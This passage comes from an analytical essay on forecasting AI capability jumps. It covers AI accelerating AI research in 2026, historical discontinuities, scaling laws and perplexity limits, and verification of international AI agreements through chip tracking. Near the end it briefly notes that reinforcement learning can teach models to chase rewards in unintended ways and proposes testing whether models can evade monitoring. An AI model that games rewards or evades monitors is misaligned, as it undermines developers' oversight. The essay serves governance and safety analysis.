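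The distinction affects how much warning the world gets, because new chip factories take a long time to build. If a developer first had to sell its AI's labour to chipmakers and their suppliers, the world would see that AI had become enormously powerful, and countries such as the Netherlands, home of the equipment maker ASML, would have some influence over what happened next. One reader of the essay objected that AI has so far advanced through growth in hardware, algorithms and spending together, and saw no reason for algorithms to start outpacing the other two just as AI becomes dangerous.

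### Experiments need compute, and ideas get harder to find

AI researchers spend much of their time testing ideas, which requires chips. If experiments take 40% of a project's time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project goes only 2.5 times as fast. More or faster AI workers would not help, because they would all be waiting for the same chips.

The evaluator METR (2026) found a similar problem when it interpreted an eightfold rise in the amount of code that Anthropic's researchers produced. Code is only one part of research, so eight times as much code can mean much less than eight times as much research. If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers would shift their time to that work as coding became faster. METR calculated that, in this case, coding would have to become at least 23 times faster before researchers produced eight times as much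 code.

One main reply is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. The other is that AI might choose experiments better than people do. *TastyBench*, a proposal for measuring this ability, describes it as a multiplier on compute, because a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same chips. Both replies are weaker for methods that help only in very large training runs, because researchers cannot test those methods with little compute.

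The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) raises a different difficulty in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that good ideas become harder to find in nearly every field. In the United States, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. The productivity of chip research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because the industry greatly increased its research effort.

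The chip figures suggest a high r, of about five. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, they doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, while research effort grew 18-fold, or about four doublings. Chip research had growing budgets and equipment as well as more people, and r would have been lower with fixed equipment. Even so, the example shows that research can become much harder while r stays well above 1. Those who doubt a software-only takeoff need to show that AI research gets harder fast enough to outweigh the growing workforce.

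Thorstad's doubts about whether the acceleration could last are more persuasive. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve to the history of world population that reached infinity in 2026. The curve described the past well, but population growth then slowed. An r above 1 could likewise fall below 1 after a few doublings. That would rule out the most extreme scenarios, in which AI becomes thousands of times more intelligent, but a few quick doublings might still carry a model past a dangerous threshold before outsiders noticed.

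### AI doing AI research in 2026

To measure r directly, a company would have to stop adding hardware, let AI do the research and see whether each doubling of software took less time than the last. The measurements published in 2026 are only indirect evidence about r, because they come from companies with rapidly growing hardware and people still in charge of the research.

*Research acceleration* (2026), a November report by OpenAI, shows how much of its researchers' work AI agents can do alone. From March to October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Agents succeeded in 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of those to write the code that serves models to users. According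 to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI cautions that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

These figures describe the labour going into research, while r depends on how much progress that labour produces. OpenAI's agents worked 11 times as many hours per researcher in October as in May. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives OpenAI's rate of progress since August 2025 as 16.4 points a year on an internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year for frontier models since late 2024. The difference is small for so much extra labour, but the two rates cover different periods, and much of the agents' recent work has probably not reached a finished model yet, so the comparison does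 not establish that r is low.

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Under Greenblatt's discount for parallel work, a 40% cut in headcount is a cut of about 30% in effective labour, which suggests that staff value compute and labour equally. Changing his weights to match lowers his estimate of r from 0.9 to about 0.7. Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence, but these suggest that compute limits research more than he assumed.

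People also still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. Software-only takeoff requires AI to supply the ideas too, so current experience may be weak evidence about r after full automation.

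The best evidence against a tight compute limit is a test of how well AI chooses experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts the same eight open-ended AI research problems and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same score. The best model was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

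If compute has Greenblatt's weight of 0.4, a 2.3-fold gain in its efficiency makes research about 40% faster (2.3^0.4 ≈ 1.4). Repeated doublings would raise r, because better software would then get more out of the fixed supply of compute as well as expand the workforce. But the three-month trend is less certain than it looks, because Jaffe and Sherburn found a doubling time of 14.6 months and no break in the trend when they measured the models by final performance instead. They also chose the problems in advance, so the test does not measure the ability to decide what is worth studying. It also does not show how quickly good ideas run out.

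Other tests suggest that AI is weaker at choosing what to study. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models compare pairs of AI safety research proposals. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another about 77% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a Princeton-led team gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors rejected both results. The agents had dropped promising ideas early and spent less than half of their AI model budget, so poor judgement seems to have held them back more than a lack of compute. The study covered only two projects, so it is a useful counterexample but can't establish a trend.

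The strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up AI development comes from METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data, published on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

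This shows that AI labour can raise the pace of progress without a matching rise in the growth of compute, but it does not show that r is above 1. Adding a large AI workforce to a human one should speed up progress once, whatever r is. The speed-up would imply an r above 1 only if the pace kept rising on fixed hardware, and Anthropic's hardware was still growing. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months but had little confidence in that judgement. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the gain, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

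Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. If the true gain was even half that large, most of it did not translate into faster improvement of the models, as the compute objection predicts.

Outsiders could not easily have seen the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and that the rate was otherwise unchanged. The doubling became clear when METR added models that Anthropic had not released. The public report also omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers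 how to go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Satellite images of the company's data centres would have shown only the expected growth in hardware.

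## Whether jumps in capability can be predicted

Outsiders who can learn little from a building's exterior might still estimate how close a project is to a dangerous capability by extrapolating from past performance. If performance has improved steadily for years, they can work out roughly when it will reach a worrying level, but this method fails if performance jumps.

### Large jumps in the history of technology

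A *discontinuity* is a jump in performance that would have taken many years at the earlier rate of progress. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research project AI Impacts, looks for historical examples. The researchers drew on their own knowledge, online searches and outside suggestions. They offered $50 to $500 for strong examples, according to Discover magazine. For each candidate, they chose a measure, such as the length of the longest bridge, and gathered historical data on it.

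The researchers measured each jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new machine now reaches 800 units, it has added 200 units in five years. At the old rate that would have taken 100 years, so the machine is 95 years early. The table shows how many jumps the researchers found in 38 trends.

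| | All jumps | Clear breaks from a well-established trend |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps of ten years or more | 88 | 20 |
| Jumps of a hundred years or more | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with a jump of a hundred years or more | 15 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

Ten events produced the 14 large, clear jumps, because one invention can cause jumps in several trends. One of these events was the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which in 1858 put the speed of short messages 2,085 years ahead of its earlier trend. On average, large, clear jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in a trend.

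AI Impacts treats these counts as a loose upper bound on how often technology in general jumps, because it deliberately looked where it expected to find jumps. The size of a jump also depends on the curve that researchers draw through the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a giant British steamship, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing at a steady percentage rate, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if their growth had been speeding up, as the record of British warships suggests.

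Neither of the two AI trends, the ratings of chess programs and the error rate in an image-recognition contest, contained a jump of more than ten years' worth of progress. That is weak reassurance, because the contest had only two years of earlier results and ten years is a very long time in AI.

Some jumps in one trend can be predicted from another. The first test of an intercontinental missile, in 1957, put the speed at which a weapon could cross the Atlantic about 500 years ahead of its trend. But a missile that coasts most of the way must reach about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean at all. Anyone who had followed the growing range of rockets could have worked out that the first one to get across would be far faster than any aircraft.

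### The atomic bomb

In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT, weight for weight. By 1945 the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful, and by 1960 it was 5 million times as powerful, according to Katja Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015).

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the 1945 bomb came about 7,000 years earlier than the previous trend in explosive power would have predicted. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT to almost twice its power, or about two doublings. At that pace, the eleven more doublings needed to reach the bomb's 4,500 times the power of TNT would have taken roughly 5,500 years. AI Impacts' more exact data give the higher figure, and other ways of fitting the earlier trend still give more than 3,000 years.

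The investment behind this jump was much more gradual. The Manhattan Project's plants and workforce grew over several years, while the explosive power of its bombs stayed at zero until July 1945. An observer who saw and understood the construction at Oak Ridge could have had more than two years' warning, but would have had none from plotting the power of American explosives.

*What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) gives two reasons why no weak atomic bombs came first. Nuclear reactions release roughly a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones. A bomb also needs a critical mass to start the chain reaction, so engineers could not begin with a small, weak version and improve it. By contrast, the first jet-powered cars to beat the land speed record were only slightly faster than their rivals, and then improved rapidly.

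One reader objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible. The American Davy Crockett yielded only about 10 tons of TNT, and a bomb made from poor-quality plutonium may fizzle. Another reader replied that the Davy Crockett was still powerful for its weight, and that the important question is whether a weak bomb would have been much easier to build in 1945. If it needed nearly as much scarce material, nobody had a reason to build it first.

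The jump almost disappears when explosives are compared by cost. AI Impacts estimates that an early plutonium bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, or $111,000 with development costs included. TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure leaves out the rest of the bomb, but it gives no sign that nuclear explosions were suddenly cheap. The sudden change was in how compact explosives were, which allowed a single aircraft to destroy a city. Forecasters therefore have to choose the right measure as well as the right curve to fit to it.

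No trend in explosives could have predicted the atomic bomb. A few years before it existed, even physicists generally thought such a weapon impossible, according to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* They changed their minds because of the discovery of fission and a theory that let them calculate how much energy a bomb might release. AI researchers have no comparable theory of which abilities a larger model will have.

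### Christiano and Yudkowsky on a slightly worse version

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, because it should be easier to make and many companies would profit from it. He suggested using world output as a test. If he is right, it will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

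Yudkowsky expects a jump in AI capability more like the one that came with the atomic bomb. *Will there be a discontinuity in AI capabilities?* describes one of his main examples, the evolution of humans from ancestors like chimpanzees. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, but only humans build rockets. If a modest change in design can produce such a large change in ability, AI developers might stumble on a similar design change.

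Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, so apes were under no pressure to improve at it steadily. AI companies measure how useful their systems are and work hard to improve them, so they should find the intermediate gains that did not occur in evolution. This argument is good for abilities that companies want to sell, but weaker for those that nobody is trying to produce or measure, which may include some dangerous skills.

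Yudkowsky has also compared AI with a nuclear pile. Grace points out that this analogy is about the moment when a pile of uranium goes from almost inert to extremely reactive, not about the power of bombs. If each fission causes 0.98 more on average, one fission leads to a chain of about 50 in total. At 0.99 the chain is about 100, and at 1 or above it can grow without limit. Self-improving software would behave similarly if r, the measure of research returns in the previous section, rose past 1.

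AI Impacts took a view closer to Christiano's on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a broad range of abilities like a person's. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, it thought a large jump quite unlikely for a typical technology, and found the arguments that AGI is different "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

The two sides disagree less about speed than they seem to. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that many of Yudkowsky's arguments from 2008 also support progress that is very fast but continuous. Such progress may give little more warning than a jump. If performance doubles every four months, for example, a system half as good as the latest one appears only four months before it.

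Neither man forecast progress in mathematics accurately from his general view. In a 2021 debate, they estimated the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano put it at about 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so Yudkowsky's forecast was better, though both men had thought the outcome unlikely.

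### What scaling laws predict

One measure of AI does follow a smooth curve. A language model predicts text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Its *loss* is its average prediction error:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

If a model always gives the right token a probability of 50%, its loss is 0.69. At 60%, the loss is 0.51. *Perplexity* is the same measure on another scale, equal to e^loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss.

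A *scaling law* is a formula that relates loss to the resources used in training. A simple version is

loss = E + A / C^α

Here C is the training compute, and E is the loss that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate E, A and α from small training runs and extrapolate to large ones. If α is 0.05, ten times as much compute cuts the removable part of the loss by about 11%. OpenAI used this kind of extrapolation to plan GPT-4, because a company wants some idea of the result before paying for an enormous run.

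But loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it does not determine what a model can do. Suppose that one token in every 10,000 determines whether a piece of attack code works, and that the model's probability of getting such tokens right rises from 1% to 90%. The model goes from nearly always failing to usually succeeding. Its loss on those tokens falls by ln 90, or about 4.5, but its overall loss falls by only 0.00045.

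A test score also doesn't always track the probability a model assigns to the right answer. On a multiple-choice question, the model's probability for the correct option might rise from 20% to 30%, but it will still choose wrongly if its probability for a wrong option has risen to 35%. Average scores over many tests are therefore easier to predict than the score on any one test.

### Emergent abilities

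In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On some arithmetic tests, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. *Scaling laws*, an online guide, describes such abilities as staying flat across many orders of magnitude before they improve suddenly.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. When a model gets credit only for a completely correct answer, steady improvement can look sudden. They rescored arithmetic answers by how close each was to correct, and the sharp jump became a smooth increase. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition systems by using similarly strict scoring.

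If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it gets all ten right with probability p^10.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Chance that all ten are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

The average number of correct steps rises by less than a quarter, but the chance of a completely correct answer rises more than eightfold. Someone who recorded only complete answers would see the model go from almost useless to reliable.

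The title of the 2023 paper asks whether emergent abilities are a "mirage". The word reasonably describes many of them when the aim is prediction, because a forecaster using a better measure of ability could have seen the improvement coming. But it is misleading about safety, because many dangerous acts are all-or-nothing. An attacker who gets through nine of ten barriers has not reached the data, so a smooth improvement in skill can still produce a real jump in what the attacker can do.

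The scoring method does not explain every jump. In some later experiments, models stayed at the level of random guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, even when researchers used a continuous score. Finding the right score is also much easier after a jump, because beforehand researchers may not know which steps the task requires or that they should test for it.

### Breaks in the trend of general capability

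METR's *time horizon* shows progress as a trend, even when each task is scored all-or-nothing. METR times people on a large set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In the ten-step example, a model with 0.80 accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about three steps. At 0.90 accuracy, the number rises to six or seven, and at 0.99 to about 69. A forecaster who knows how long a dangerous task takes a skilled person can then estimate from the trend when models will be able to do it.

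The time horizon on METR's original plot doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When asked to design new evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. A single time horizon can therefore be badly wrong for some kinds of work.

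Progress on both main measures of general capability has sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index, which combines many tests, began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% in October 2024. These changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of *reinforcement learning*, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.

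Neither acceleration is a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, but both would have made forecasts based on the earlier trend too low. Extending the index's old trend from April 2024 would have underestimated progress after two years by about 1.8 years' worth at the old rate. AI Impacts' data also include changes of pace, such as in record airspeeds, which rose by 16 miles per hour a year before 1956 and by 129 afterwards.

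METR found a further acceleration at Anthropic since October 2025, which surprised many specialists, including its own team. thezvi writes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, whereas METR estimated a speedup of about 2 times. thezvi also says the result is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress written by members of the AI Futures Project.

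Others think the same scenario, *AI 2027*, is too fast. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares it with OpenAI's data on its own researchers' work. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend implied. Naam argues that tests with clear right answers exaggerate what AI can do in messy real work.

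These findings can both be correct. Scores on checkable tests have risen faster than most people expected, while usefulness in real projects has risen more slowly than the scores suggest. Which trend matters more for warning depends on the danger. It is fairly easy to check whether someone has broken into a computer, so progress in hacking probably follows the test scores more closely than progress in choosing research questions does.

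### Hacking and mathematics

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, was a modest step in general capability but a large one in hacking. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on the model, estimates that Anthropic made more than eight months' worth of progress on Epoch AI's index in two months. By AI Impacts' method, the model was only about six months ahead of the trend, but its hacking ability alarmed many people.

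The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *What I learned this week*, attributed the apparent jump to the way attacks combine several steps. Earlier models could find individual weaknesses in a program, such as a missing check on the size of an input, but Mythos could link five of them into a working attack. Patel doubted that the model's intelligence was far above the earlier trend.

A modest improvement at each step of an attack can greatly increase how often the whole attack succeeds. A model that gets each of five steps right 60% of the time completes the attack 8% of the time, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time completes it 59% of the time. A slightly worse version came first, as Christiano would expect, but people who were waiting for complete attacks did not see its failures as a warning.

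OpenAI's regular testing detected a jump in its models' mathematical ability immediately, but didn't predict when it would happen. For more than a year, the company had evaluated its models partly by giving them open problems. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that groundbreaking results began once the company upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Former mathematicians on its staff saw the model resolve, one after another, questions they had long thought about.

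Many people expected AI to improve at both hacking and mathematics eventually. But Pachocki, who runs research at an AI company, writes that it was not at all clear in advance at which model or loss either ability would become transformative. Yudkowsky, who has long warned about such companies, agrees. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, he said that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

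Cryptography may be a newer case. In early December 2026, American security agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Eight large technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid switch to codes designed to resist quantum computers. In *AI #197*, thezvi took this as a reminder that AI will gain abilities people were not considering, some of which will seem obvious afterwards.

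### Perplexity as a yardstick

Pachocki nevertheless proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress. On OpenAI's main internal test set, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.80 for the newest models. He expects more transformative abilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor AI.

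The proposal is attractive because a company can measure loss without deciding in advance which skills are dangerous, and can keep using the measure after models approach the top score on particular tests. Ordinary tests soon stop being useful for comparing new models. Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 86.4%, but later models could gain only a few more points, partly because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

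Pachocki also lists weaknesses. Companies use different data, so their loss figures are hard to compare. Nobody knows how much of the remaining loss is unavoidable, and as models approach that minimum, smaller reductions may bring larger gains in ability. Most importantly, loss reflects only pretraining, so it doesn't measure the gains from reasoning and later training.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, helped establish scaling laws in 2020. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but lists three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. His strongest evidence is a comparison of OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index. The figures below come from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

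| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. Epoch AI estimates that frontier models gain 14 points a year, so this is about a year and a half of progress. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability "but not an upper bound".

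Kaplan also objects that companies under such a limit could manipulate the measure it depends on. He adds that they might train smaller models and rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase rewards in ways its developers did not intend. He would rather combine a general capability score with direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and auditors working inside companies.

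The evidence from GPT-4o and o3 is persuasive against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki proposed a broader one. The evidence also applies mainly to the period from 2023 to late 2025, when OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from later stages of training. thezvi notes that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, and that pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3. Loss may therefore be more informative about recent models. However, Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes partly from how the company measured it.

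Compute is the quantity that outsiders can most easily estimate, but it is no better for predicting jumps in capability. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, which Faisal reports was far below outside estimates. If those were 16-bit calculations, about 58,000 H100-equivalents running at a fifth of their theoretical speed could do 10²⁶ of them in 100 days. If they were 8-bit calculations, which the chips perform twice as fast, about 29,000 would be enough. Colossus 2 has at least 25 times the larger number, so the size of the largest sites was a poor guide to what these models needed.

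### A general trend and a particular skill

A fairly accurate forecast of general capability can still give little warning of a particular danger. Suppose a model initially gets each step of a task right 80% of the time, and its error rate halves every six months. The table shows how often it would complete ten-step and fifty-step tasks, again assuming independent mistakes.

| Month | Accuracy per step | Completes ten steps | Completes fifty steps |
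|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 11% | 0.001% |
| 6 | 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 12 | 0.95 | 60% | 8% |
| 18 | 0.975 | 78% | 28% |
| 24 | 0.9875 | 88% | 53% |

An evaluator who tried the fifty-step task 100 times at month 6 would probably see no successes. A year later, the model would succeed more than a quarter of the time. If the evaluator had measured individual steps, the model would have shown steady progress from the start, and a forecaster could have predicted the later results quite well.

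This is harder to do for a real danger, because the evaluator has to think of the danger, know roughly which steps it involves and test the model with the tools an attacker would use. Real mistakes are also not independent. A model may correct its own errors, which makes long tasks easier than the table implies, or it may fail repeatedly at one step because it lacks the necessary knowledge. In that case, a single improvement could turn near-certain failure into success, and the average accuracy per step would give little warning.

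Evaluators can test for known dangers such as hacking by giving a model parts of the task long before it can do all of it, and treating partial success as a warning. For dangers nobody has thought of, they have only general measures, which can indicate that new abilities are likely but not which ones. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI may not currently be testing for the abilities he expects next. Both kinds of measurement require access to the newest models, which companies often use internally before outsiders can test them.

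## What inspectors can verify for AI, compared with nuclear material

Evaluators can examine a company's newest AI models only with its permission, and a rival government would want firmer assurance. Nuclear agreements provide it by obliging states to declare their material and admit inspectors. A similar arrangement for AI faces a technical problem, because computation leaves much less to measure than enrichment does, and a political one, because inspectors may learn more than they came to check.

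### Why states refuse inspections

When two rivals both build weapons, they often end up poorer with the same balance of power. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argued that states seldom agree to stop because monitoring must give a good chance of catching cheating without exposing so much else that the monitored state becomes easier to defeat, and often no arrangement does both.

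By their account, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 war because it expected the United States to use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had something to hide. That can't explain the early years, when Iraq was hiding the purpose of Al Hakam. Their interwar example supports the argument more clearly. Britain resisted general inspections for fear of revealing its military weaknesses, and the most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which spies could count.

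Their mathematical model also shows why the speed of a weapons programme matters. Suppose a cheating state has a probability p of completing its weapon each month, and its rival has a probability t of detecting unfinished work. Leaving out the discount on future gains, an agreement without inspectors can hold if

(p + t(1 − p)) × S ≥ p × G − k

S is the total benefit of the agreement, which is the most the rival can offer in return for compliance. G is what the cheat gains from having the weapon, compared with its position if the agreement collapses, and k is the monthly cost of the work. The table uses the invented values S = 10, G = 100 and k = 1.

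| Average time to complete the weapon | Monthly chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 50 months | 8% |
| 20 months | 37% |
| 10 months | 89% |
| 5 months | Even certain detection is not enough |

The last row assumes that the rival can react only once a month. Even then, a long build-up makes an agreement much easier to enforce, because a cheater has to escape detection many times. Inspectors can raise the chance of detecting a short build-up, and they also see things that satellites and spies do not.

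### Four technologies on two scales

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, argued in 2023 that the severity of this conflict depends on a technology's *distinguishability* (how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones) and its *integration* (how widely armed forces and the economy use it). An agreement needs closer inspection when the uses look alike, and close inspection exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used. Agreements are least likely when both are true.

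One study of 24 technologies tested whether arms control is harder when military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart. In 1964, talks on freezing missile numbers failed partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, and Moscow rejected the inspections needed to distinguish them. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in underground silos that satellites could recognise, and the two sides agreed on limits without inspections. In space, military and civilian technology became harder to distinguish over time. The superpowers signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, when satellites had only a few uses. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. By then, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it.

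Vaynman and Volpe themselves placed nuclear technology and biotechnology on the scales. The other two placements in the table apply their criteria to technologies they did not classify.

| Technology | Are uses easy to tell apart? | Integration | Prospects for a verified agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | No | Low | Fair, with intrusive inspections |
| Biotechnology | No | High | Poor |
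| Nanofactories | No | Low now, very high if they work | Poor once they spread |
| Frontier AI | No | High and rising | Poor for its uses, better for its chips |

An enrichment plant can supply power stations or bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. But they learn little there about a country's tanks, ships or other industries. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear technology, yet did not mention wider military risks.

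Civilian and military uses of biotechnology are also hard to tell apart, and drug companies, hospitals and farms all depend on it, which helps explain why the treaty on biological weapons has no routine inspections. A nanofactory would be harder still to inspect, because the same machine would make medical devices or weapons depending on its data file, and an inspector might see the designs of half a country's industry. An agreement on nanofactories would be easier to verify early on, as with satellites in 1967.

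For inspectors, frontier AI is similar to biotechnology, because the same model can write business software or plan a cyberattack, and a data centre may hold the secrets of thousands of customers. The most advanced AI chips are a partial exception, because they have few other uses and only a few companies can make them. Verification is much harder when AI runs outside data centres. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile devices that use AI, such as weapons.

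### Tracking chips from the factory

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisory board, calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, because frontier AI requires it. Governments could control where the hardware goes, or change its design to let them monitor and limit its use.

Tracking new chips looks feasible because so few companies are involved. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three firms make that memory, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory, follow it through testing and packaging, and confirm its arrival at a declared data centre. Governments would have to stop production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor.

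Existing chips are harder to track because many changed hands before anyone kept such records. States would declare the chips they have, and investigators would search for the rest, facing the difficulties with small sites described earlier. Inspectors could start work at declared sites immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes them counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed.

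Future chips might be able to prove their location. A server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second of the message being sent, the chip must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Using several servers can narrow down its position. The key is the weak point, because anyone who extracts it can sign replies from another machine.

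Chips are easier to account for than uranium because each is a separate object that can carry its own serial number, whereas a plant that processes tonnes of uranium always has some measurement error. But a chip, unlike highly enriched uranium, is dangerous only if somebody uses it for forbidden work.

### Where to set a compute threshold

Many proposals define forbidden work by the amount of compute it uses. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the EU's AI Office above a threshold of about 10²⁵ calculations, as the forum post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* explains. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much stricter limits. Its draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would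 also require monitoring of every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents.

The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach each threshold if they ran at a fifth of their theoretical speed.

| Threshold | Rule | 16 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Approval and monitoring (draft treaty) | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | Ban (draft treaty) | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
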